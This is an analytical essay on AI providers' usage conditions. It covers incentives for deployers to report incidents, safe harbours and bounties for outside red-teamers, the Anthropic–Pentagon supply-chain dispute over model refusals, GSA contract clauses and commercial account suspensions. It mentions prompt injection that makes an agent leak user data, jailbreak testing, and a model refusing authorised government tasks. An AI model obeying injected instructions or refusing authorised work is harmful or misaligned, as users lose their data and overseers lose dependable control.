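Researchers could look for the same toys again in spring 2027 and record which Amazon had approved, which had moved to another shop and which had disappeared. They could then buy those still on sale and repeat the tests. Comparing sales in New York before and after 22 February with sales in states without a ban would help separate the law's effect from Amazon's.

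## Keeping deployers and researchers willing to report problems

Suppose the health chatbot company finds in its logs that 30 users received advice on changing a dose before a clinician had approved it. The provider can't see the approvals, so it may never learn of the mistake unless the company reports it. The company knows that if it does, it could lose access to the model its product runs on.

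### When reporting pays

A deployer that considers only its own costs will report an incident if:

*R* − *H* < *p* × *C*

Here *R* is the penalty after reporting and *H* is the value of any help the deployer receives. *C* is the penalty for concealment, and *p* is the chance that the provider or funder discovers a concealed incident. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
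|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 20, *H* = 0, *p* = 10%, *C* = 100 | 20 | 10 | Conceal |
| The penalty after reporting falls to 5 | 5 | 10 | Report |
| The deployer receives help worth 15 | 5 | 10 | Report |
| The chance of discovery rises to 25% | 20 | 25 | Report |
| The penalty for concealment rises to 250 | 20 | 25 | Report |

The last change is often impossible. If losing access would already close the company, the provider can't make the penalty for concealment two and a half times as severe. Closer monitoring can raise the chance of discovery. A confidential reporting channel for the deployer's staff can too, because the clinician who should have approved the 30 answers probably knows that nobody asked for approval.

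The comparison leaves out conscience and embarrassment, which also affect whether people report. It covers only incidents the company knows about, and a company that expects a heavy penalty after reporting has a reason not to read its logs.

### How aviation separated reporting from punishment

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their certificates. In 1975 it started a voluntary programme for reporting safety problems. It then asked NASA, the space agency, to receive the reports, because it expected people to report more if the regulator never learned their names. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how the system works:

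1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA a report with a strip that carries the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
3. NASA deletes everything else that could identify the people involved, then publishes its findings and alerts the FAA to urgent hazards.

The FAA doesn't use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, for example from an air traffic controller, it may still find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspension if four things are true:

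- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached, so a pilot can't use the reporting system to escape responsibility for a crash.

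The waiver leaves a pilot who files promptly better off than one who stays silent, even if a controller saw the incident. That gives pilots a reason to report when they think someone else may have noticed, and the ban on using the reports removes much of the risk of reporting an incident nobody else noticed.

NASA has received over 1.5 million reports since its reporting system began operating in April 1976, according to Boldmethod, a pilot-training site. Many people, then, will describe safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a body that doesn't punish them. We can't tell what share of their mistakes they report, because nobody counts the unreported mistakes. A rise in reports could mean more mistakes, more flights or more trust in NASA. The total also includes no comparison with pilots who lacked immunity, so we can't use it to separate the effect of immunity from that of an easy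 form.

Counts from the public database are even harder to interpret. Fewer than 20 per cent of submitted reports enter it, according to the FAA, so a count of near misses there partly reflects which reports NASA selected. The system also doesn't process accident reports.

An AI provider usually receives problem reports, judges them and decides whether to suspend the customer. An independent body could receive the reports instead, but it would have trouble hiding who sent them, because describing the fault may identify the company. A report that a talking dinosaur for four-year-olds discussed knives may point to a single company, whereas a report that a pilot entered the wrong altitude could describe thousands of people. The body could still warn other deployers about the fault without naming the product.

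### What deployers must report

Some of the clearest legal deadlines apply to companies that develop models. *Deviant Machines* (2026) gives the deadlines in California and the European Union. The table lists them alongside the rule for American life-science grants and the requests that two providers make.

| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most advanced models, under California law | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is an imminent risk |
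| Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, under EU law | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipients of American life-science grants | Work that may have become dangerous gain-of-function research | 24 hours |
| Anyone who knows of a security incident at OpenAI | The incident | "Immediately" |
| Anthropic's users | Outputs that may be inaccurate, biased or harmful | None |

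Only the grant rule clearly binds an organisation that reports to a funder it depends on. Even a laboratory that reports promptly could lose its funding.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies impose no such duty. Anthropic writes "please notify us", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, and lists an email address to which users "can report" safety problems. OpenAI asks people, without conditions, to report security incidents, but mentions neither a penalty for staying silent nor protection for the person who reports. A toymaker that discovered its toy bear was talking about sex would have to guess how OpenAI would respond if it reported the problem.

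This gap can also make it harder for developers to meet their own legal duties to report incidents. They can report only the incidents they know about, and the deployer may be the first to hear from a frightened parent or an injured patient.

### How much goes unreported

The evidence that AI companies report too little is indirect. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and news stories. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while journalists may lose interest in incidents as they become routine. Its authors suspect that under-reporting "heavily dominates", but don't measure it.

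Silence is also difficult to interpret. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in their filings to the US securities regulator. When a filing omitted the relevant risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost.

Published incident counts can make honest companies look worse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its numbers depend on who publishes, and that companies with mature disclosure programmes become more visible. A provider that ranked its deployers by the number of incidents they reported would make the more open ones look worse and discourage further reports.

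Incidents can also go unreported without anyone deciding to conceal them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six steps between a harm and a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If, for illustration, 70 per cent of incidents survived each step, about 12 in 100 would reach the database. A promise of immunity that made everyone report would raise that to only about 17, because incidents would still be lost at the other five steps. Protection for reporters therefore works best alongside good logs.

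A provider could estimate under-reporting among its customers by comparing the incidents they report with those found in an audit. Suppose health chatbot companies report 40 unapproved answers in three months. The provider's staff check a random sample of approval logs and find 50, of which 10 had been reported. That suggests the companies report about one incident in five, or 40 out of roughly 200. If the companies delete the records of incidents they conceal, the audit will miss some of those incidents and the real total will be higher than this estimate.

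### Why outside testers need protection

Outside testers often have to break a usage policy to do their work, since testing whether a model will write hate speech means asking it to. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over such testing. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model copied existing images. It gave him no warning, reason or refund, and the costs quickly reached hundreds of dollars.

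A suspension also ends whatever other research the person was doing with the account. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who delayed work, chose less sensitive topics or shared findings only with friends. These examples come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem was. The discussions didn't include people who had abandoned safety research altogether, which could make the problem look smaller than it is.

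Longpre and colleagues proposed that providers make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from civil lawsuits, including claims under American laws against computer hacking and bypassing copyright protections, though it could not protect them from criminal charges. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts. The provider could let a university or non-profit approve researchers in advance, or it could review suspensions quickly and restore accounts closed by mistake.

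In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the rules, avoid harming users and report what they found promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection, including a criminal claiming to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues also insisted that the company not be the only judge of good faith.

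### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise researchers

OpenAI widened its safe harbour after seeing an early draft of the proposal, to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers in February 2025.

A November 2025 copy of OpenAI's bug bounty policy promises safe harbour for "model issues research" that follows its rules. Researchers must use their own accounts and keep the details of vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI authorises publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. OpenAI asks researchers to report jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) through a separate form and doesn't normally pay for these reports.

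OpenAI added a safety bounty in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers problems such as a hidden instruction on a web page that makes an AI agent leak a user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. According to SecurityWeek, it follows the earlier bounty's rules, with some additions. General jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI runs a separate bounty for biological risks, which requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement.

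Anthropic's protection is narrower. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers technical flaws in its websites and applications but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". The bounty policy it published in May 2026 keeps the same safe-harbour promise and also excludes jailbreaks. The company welcomes emailed reports of jailbreaks but doesn't promise in writing that the testing behind them won't count as a breach.

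Approved testers can look for some jailbreaks openly. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives them a free version of the company's latest model and pays up to $35,000 for a method that reliably extracts dangerous biological information. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for Anthropic and many others, launched a standard safe harbour text for good-faith AI research that any company can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* says that adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, but doesn't name any adopters. The field for this safe harbour is blank in Anthropic's May 2026 policy, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic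 hadn't adopted the text.

| Text | Research it covers | Promise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bug bounty policy | Security and model research under its rules | Safe harbour | OpenAI controls when researchers can publish vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | Technical flaws in its systems | No legal action | Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Jailbreaks on biological threats | Authorised testing and possible payment | Approved testers only, under a non-disclosure agreement |
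| HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* | Good-faith AI research on the adopter's own systems | No legal action, and a limited exemption from the usage policy | No express promise to keep accounts open |

The last limit matters because a classifier can suspend an account before anyone checks whether the safe harbour applies. The exemption gives the researcher a good argument for getting the account back, but a deadline for restoring it would be more useful.

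Confidentiality terms are harder to judge. A method for extracting biological weapons information from a model shouldn't be published while it still works. Once the provider has fixed the fault, other providers and the public can learn from it, so a permanent veto over publication mainly protects the provider's reputation. A better clause would let the researcher publish after 90 days with dangerous details removed.

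### When the fault lies in someone else's product

Consumer groups such as PIRG test finished products, which may combine a toymaker's software with models from two or three providers. HackerOne's text covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a tester who finds a fault in such a toy would need the toymaker's permission as well as the provider's. Anthropic asks researchers who find a flaw that affects several AI services to report it separately to each one. To do that, the researcher has to work out whose models the product uses, which even PIRG couldn't establish for some of the toys it tested.

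A better arrangement would let the tester send one report to the toymaker, which knows its suppliers and can forward it to them. If the toymaker doesn't reply within a week, the tester could send it directly to any provider named on the packaging, under the same protection.

Testing also creates a risk for the deployer. When PIRG talked to Kumma, its questions reached OpenAI through FoloToy's account, so any classifier that flagged them would have flagged FoloToy. A deployer that invites outside tests, or attacks its own product as OpenAI recommends, could trigger a warning too. Providers should let deployers give testers a separate identifier and should exclude that traffic when they count breaches. To stop deployers from hiding real customers behind the identifier, providers can cap the number of requests made with it and check a sample of them.

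### The case against leniency

Protecting deployers that report incidents can also protect careless ones. In the first row of the table on reporting costs, the deployer conceals the incident and expects to lose 10. If the penalty after reporting falls to 5, it reports the incident and loses 5. A safeguard that costs 7 and is certain to prevent the incident is worth buying when the expected loss is 10, but not when it is 5. The lower penalty therefore means the provider hears about more incidents, but it may also cause more of them.

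This objection doesn't justify returning to a penalty of 20, because the company would then conceal the incident. With a penalty of 8, the company would still lose less by reporting than by staying silent, and the safeguard would still be worth buying. The provider can't set the penalty that precisely because it doesn't know the exact chance of discovery. But it can waive the suspension and still make the company pay for the repair, which costs more when the fault is serious.

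A clause for the health chatbot could read:

> If the chatbot gives a user an answer that this agreement forbids, the deployer must tell the provider's safety contact within two working days of when it learned or should have learned of it, or within 24 hours if anyone may come to serious harm. The deployer must also switch off the faulty feature within 24 hours, keep the records and estimate how many users received such answers. If the deployer does this in good faith, the provider will not suspend the account, end the contract or claim damages because of the incident, but it may keep the faulty feature off until the chatbot passes the test in Annex A. The deployer loses this protection if it conceals an incident, alters records, intends the harm, or repeats a breach because it did not make a promised repair. If the parties disagree, the reviewer named in Annex B decides within ten working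 days. Until then the account stays open and the faulty feature stays off. Neither party may punish an employee or outside tester who reports a fault in good faith and has taken care not to harm users.

The deadline is shorter than aviation's 10 days because a pilot's mistake usually ends with the flight, while a faulty chatbot can repeat its mistake with every user. A chatbot that gets 200 personal questions a day would get 2,000 more in 10 days. The words "should have learned" come from the FAA's rule and mean that a deployer gains no advantage by not reading its logs.

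The exception for repeated breaches is deliberately narrow. If a deployer lost its protection after any second incident within a year, the penalty for reporting that incident would return to 20 and the deployer would conceal it. A deployer that promised to install a filter and never did has a much weaker claim to leniency than one that installed it and then found a different fault.

The independent reviewer addresses Longpre and colleagues' objection to companies being the only judges of good faith. The reviewer could be a lawyer or clinician whom both sides accept when they sign the agreement. The two sides would share the fee, though a small deployer may reasonably ask the provider to pay all of it.

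The provider can't control how courts, regulators or injured patients respond to a report. A patient who received the wrong dose can still sue, and the company's report may become evidence against it. This gives the provider another reason to help companies that report problems, such as by providing an engineer who can find the fault quickly.

A funder can apply the same clause to grant money instead of access. The funder would promise not to reclaim the grant or delay the next payment because of a prompt, honest report, and could release the part of the grant it had set aside for repairs. If reporting would otherwise cost the company £20,000, a £15,000 contribution to the repair would reduce that to £5,000.

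## Unequal treatment of deployers, and customers who can refuse the conditions

A ten-person health chatbot company must accept its provider's usage policy as written. The US Department of Defense refused to accept its provider's, and the dispute was still in court in November 2026. Most deployers are somewhere in between. How much a condition constrains them depends on whether they can afford to comply, whether anyone can tell if they don't, and whether they are important enough to negotiate.

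### Why the same rule weighs more on some deployers

Small firms have fewer people to write tests, keep records and answer questions, and the fixed cost of vetting takes a larger share of their income. The evidence that this affects compliance is mostly indirect. Some of it comes from a contract clause issued in September 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US government agencies. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a firm that builds a product on someone else's language model may have to meet the clause's requirements even though it doesn't control the model. The firm also depends on the model's developer for news of changes and security incidents, which a large developer selling directly to the government already has.

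The clause also lets suppliers reuse incident reports they have filed under FedRAMP, the government's security approval scheme for cloud services, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A start-up without that approval has to prepare its reports from scratch. This difference in workload doesn't show which suppliers actually comply. A provider could find out by auditing a random sample of small and large customers and comparing the results.

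Providers also find some breaches much more easily than others. In February 2026, Google noticed that customers were using the agent tool OpenClaw when the traffic strained its servers. Traffic data would not reveal a clinician who approves answers without reading them, because this adds no load to the servers. A provider that relies on traffic data will therefore catch more of the breaches that cost it money and fewer of those that happen inside a customer's office.

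Even a customer with strong reasons to watch its own systems can miss things. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* reports on a WIRED investigation alleging that an Accenture contractor connected a personal account for Anthropic's coding tool to a Pentagon network, and that the tool ran there for about two months. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, so the case is weak evidence.

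The evidence on bargaining power is more direct. OpenAI's policy openly allows exceptions for selected partners, and Anthropic wrote a separate usage policy for government customers.

A large customer may get lenient treatment without asking for it. Suppose a provider thinks that ignoring a breach carries a 5 per cent chance of a scandal costing it £10 million, an expected cost of £500,000. On financial grounds, it should cut off a customer that brings in £20,000 of profit a year and keep one that brings in £5 million, even though both have broken the same rule.

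| Reason for unequal treatment | Who has it easier | What would narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to comply | Firms with lawyers, engineers and existing certificates | Tests and forms that the provider writes once for everyone |
| Chance of detection | Firms whose safeguards leave no trace in the traffic | Audits of randomly chosen customers, including ones with no flags |
| Bargaining power | Governments and large customers | A public list of the rules that the provider has relaxed, and for what kind of customer |

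### What Anthropic refused and what the Pentagon demanded

The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under Anthropic's government policy, according to the company's court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises. A $200 million contract followed in July. In September, during negotiations over Claude's use on the department's own AI platform, the department insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision.

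In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to remove those limits as well. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

The government could have just bought a different model. Instead, it ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. On 4 March the department also sent two notices, under two different laws, designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Governments normally use this label only for companies linked to foreign adversaries. The designation also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

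The department's argument is about reliability and who is in charge. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said in a television interview on 20 November that the contractors in the department's supply chain are largely weapons developers, so a model they can't use for weapons work is a risk to that supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". These go beyond the two restrictions in Anthropic's petition. He may have had the company's ordinary policy in mind, or the two sides may disagree about what Anthropic offered.

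Amodei accepts that the military, not private companies, makes operational decisions. He says the two exceptions concern broad areas of use and leave decisions about particular operations to commanders. He also argues that today's best AI systems aren't reliable enough to control autonomous weapons. On this view, Anthropic was telling a customer what its product couldn't safely do, as an engine manufacturer might.

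Both positions are coherent. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it won't refuse halfway through, and a restriction announced in advance at least makes refusals predictable. But the department can reasonably say that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier's contract shouldn't add further limits. Anthropic can reply that a supplier may decline to sell something for a purpose it considers dangerous, and that the department is still free to buy elsewhere.

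### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The law didn't support the designation, which punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The department had "ample support" for treating Claude's restrictions as a risk |
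| Position on 20 November | The ruling remained in effect | The designation stood while Anthropic sought a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

The D.C. Circuit interpreted a different law, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this requires malicious intent. The majority held that the law concerns Anthropic's actions regardless of its motive, and said it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary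 and authorised by its contract.

The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, push updates. The majority also cited Claude's past refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved those cases. It rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the department was responding to failed contract talks and not to Anthropic's speech.

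Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Her objection matters to any provider that sells to the department. API conditions are easy to enforce because the provider controls the model, and the majority counted similar control as evidence of risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would also be a supply chain risk if it warned that it would cut off service over an unpaid bill. The majority didn't say it would be, but its reasoning has no obvious limit that would exclude such a company.

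The majority also excused the lack of notice before the designation, citing the urgency of the approaching war with Iran and concluding that a hearing wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. But the military used Claude to support operations in that war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC. The government can argue that it needed time to replace the model, but it is hard to see why the risk left no time for a hearing if the military could keep using the product.

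Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its supporters include former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed the company, pointing to Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI. The administration filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

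Although full-court rehearings are rare, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects one because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile, the dispute affects deployers that took no part in it. Depending on their contracts, defence contractors may have to find out where they use Claude, report it and stop using it if the department tells them to. A small software firm that chose Claude for its safeguards could lose its defence customers as a result. Civilian agencies are in a different position because the September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole.

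Anthropic could afford to refuse. It says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure no court has assessed, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A provider that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in.

### A government clause that overrides suppliers' policies

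The first draft of GSA's clause, released in March 2026, would have settled the question of lawful use for a much wider group of suppliers. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It explicitly exempted suppliers from having to retrain a model or change its weights. A supplier might therefore have had to switch off a separate filter but been allowed to keep the refusals the model had learned in training. An agency and a supplier could also have agreed on different terms for a particular order.

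After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a new draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the new draft limited the licence to the purposes and scope of each contract. The draft also required the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for breach of the draft's rules on bias.

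GSA issued the final wording on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", which GSA can apply before it completes the usual process for making a regulation. That process will follow and include public comments, but GSA has given no dates for it (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA planned to add the clause to its large standing supply contracts from 6 November.

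The final clause applies only where a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and handles government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause overrides a supplier's usage policy or terms of service where they conflict. Much of the clause concerns data, ownership and reporting, so some usage restrictions, such as a ban on autonomous weapons, may not conflict with it and would then still apply. A supplier that wants to keep such a ban should have it written explicitly into the order.

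GSA also gave itself the power to suspend use of a model, which deployers often complain about when providers have it. The June draft allowed GSA to suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with performance problems, and the final clause allows it to suspend use "at any time".

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025, by contrast, it was the supplier, Microsoft, that said a military customer had broken its terms. In August, The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

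Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. The review found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, including that Israel's defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and didn't read the customer's data because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records could show how much storage the ministry bought, where that storage was and which AI services the ministry used, but not whose calls were in the files or what the unit did with them. Journalists with sources inside the unit supplied that information. In May, Microsoft had said that an earlier review found no evidence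 that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

Current and former employees who had campaigned against the contract called the decision a victory but complained that it affected only one unit and left most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military in place. The Israeli army had said after the August report that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings. An Israeli official later said the withdrawal would not damage the army's capabilities. Someone sympathetic to the unit could make a more serious objection, that an American company withdrew services from a foreign intelligence agency during a war based on press reports and a review that never examined the data.

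The withdrawal may not have ended the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and the newspaper's sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped supplying services for a use that its terms forbade, which is a legitimate aim, but the Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded were not necessarily better off.

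The two cases also differ in timing. Anthropic's customer objected to the terms, and both sides knew what they disagreed about. Microsoft discovered a possible breach after the customer had used the service for years. When a customer refuses openly, the provider can decide what to do before anyone depends on the model. A large customer that signs the standard terms and ignores them is harder to deal with, particularly if the provider has promised not to monitor how the customer uses the model.

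### Conditions that protect the provider's business

Providers also use the same contracts and power to suspend accounts for commercial ends. The bans Klyman found on building competing services, or on training other models on the outputs, can hinder safety work. If the health chatbot company used its provider's model to label thousands of questions about doses, then trained a small filter on those labels, it could breach a ban on training other models even though the filter makes the chatbot safer.

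Such bans can also serve a safety purpose, because a copy trained on a model's answers may reproduce its abilities without its safeguards. A provider worried about this could let customers train filters and classifiers for their own products while still forbidding general-purpose copies.

Google's dispute with OpenClaw users was mainly about capacity and price. Some developers had connected the tool to Google's Antigravity platform to get Gemini models at a subsidised rate, and Google suspended many of them for breaking its terms. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* reports that Google said the usage had been flagged as malicious, and that a Google DeepMind executive blamed it for slowing the service for others. The article also reports that some customers said their Gmail was temporarily disrupted. Google offered limited reinstatement to people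 who hadn't known they were breaking a rule.

Google had good reason to stop people from using a subsidy meant for something else. But "malicious" describes an attacker, and most of these customers seem to have wanted cheaper tokens. Google could have told them what to change with a notice such as "you are using a discounted service with an unauthorised tool". Overuse of a coding service also doesn't justify interfering with someone's email, if that is what happened.

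OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to withdraw its models from Cursor is harder to classify. OpenAI had a reasonable ground for ending the relationship if it was right to fear that SpaceX would break the contract. But it also had a commercial reason, because Elon Musk's companies make the competing Grok models. Whatever its motive, the long notice gave Cursor's customers time to choose another model.

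Mixing commercial and safety rules makes enforcement less credible. When a provider suspends a competitor's employee for "suspicious signals", as Anthropic briefly did with OpenClaw's creator, outsiders can't tell whether it found a danger or wanted to protect its revenue. Deployers may then treat a real safety warning as a pretext. They also have less reason to report incidents to a company that might use the information to compete with them. And if a provider publishes only one total for all its suspensions, nobody can see how much of its enforcement concerns child safety and how much concerns the use of discounted tokens.

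A provider can reduce the suspicion by putting its commercial rules in a separate document, naming the type of rule in every notice, and counting safety and commercial suspensions separately. The same employee shouldn't decide whether a company is dangerous and whether it is a competitor. Some cases will still involve both types of rule, such as traffic that overloads the service and also looks like an attack, and the notice should then give both reasons.

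### Who should write the rules

Defenders of private conditions point out that companies can act much faster than legislatures. One day after PIRG published its report on the talking bear, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy. New York's ban on AI toys will take effect more than 15 months after that report. A provider can also change a bad rule in a week, while legislatures may leave one in place for decades. Defenders add that a company is entitled to choose its customers, because if it had to serve everyone who stayed within the law, its staff would have to help with uses they think will kill people.

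Critics reply that a few companies now write rules for millions of people who have no vote on them. Klyman notes that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use. Losing access to its main model may hurt a company more than a government fine would, and an agency imposing a fine would normally have to give reasons and allow an appeal. The department makes a similar argument about war, saying that elected leaders, not a software supplier, should set the limits.

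How far the critics are right depends partly on how easily a customer can switch providers. When a dozen providers offer similar models on different terms, a customer who rejects one provider's conditions can use another. But a private condition affects the customer much as a law would if only two or three models can do the job or all the providers ban the same thing. Providers of the most capable cyber models are closer to that situation, so they have a stronger duty to explain a refusal.

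Anthropic's complaint against the government is also about procedure. The company, which writes conditions for its own customers, objected in court that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's protections on notice and response. GSA's suppliers similarly asked for clearer and narrower terms. Large organisations on every side of these disputes seem to want fair procedure when someone else can cut them off.

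The safeguards in the table would leave the supplier free to decide whom it serves.

| Safeguard | What the supplier keeps | What the customer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Dated public rules, with 30 days' notice of changes | The right to write them, and to act at once against serious harm | Time to adapt the product or leave |
| A notice that names the rule and the evidence | The secrecy of its classifiers | Something specific to fix or dispute |
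| Immediate suspension only for serious harm, with a review within two days | The power to act in an emergency | A short interruption if the supplier is wrong |
| An appeal to someone who took no part in the decision | The choice of an internal reviewer for routine cases | A real chance of reversal |
| Publication of exceptions by rule and type of customer | Confidential prices and customers' names | A way to see whether large customers get easier terms |

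About one in ten appeals against Anthropic's bans succeeded in early 2026, so the right to appeal is worth having. The reviewer should come from outside the company for major customers and disputed safety decisions. Small providers may not be able to pay for their own outside reviewer, but they could share one. Governments should accept the same terms when they cut off a supplier, with secrecy where an operation requires it. For instance, the department could have told Anthropic in a classified hearing which missions it feared the model would disrupt.

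Procedure would have helped the OpenClaw users, who mainly needed to know which rule they had broken, more than Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had negotiated for months and understood each other's demands. A fair hearing would not have resolved their disagreement over whether a supplier may withhold its model from lawful military uses. Congress could settle that by defining when a supplier's openly stated restriction counts as a supply chain risk and by deciding whether to prohibit the two uses Anthropic refused to permit.
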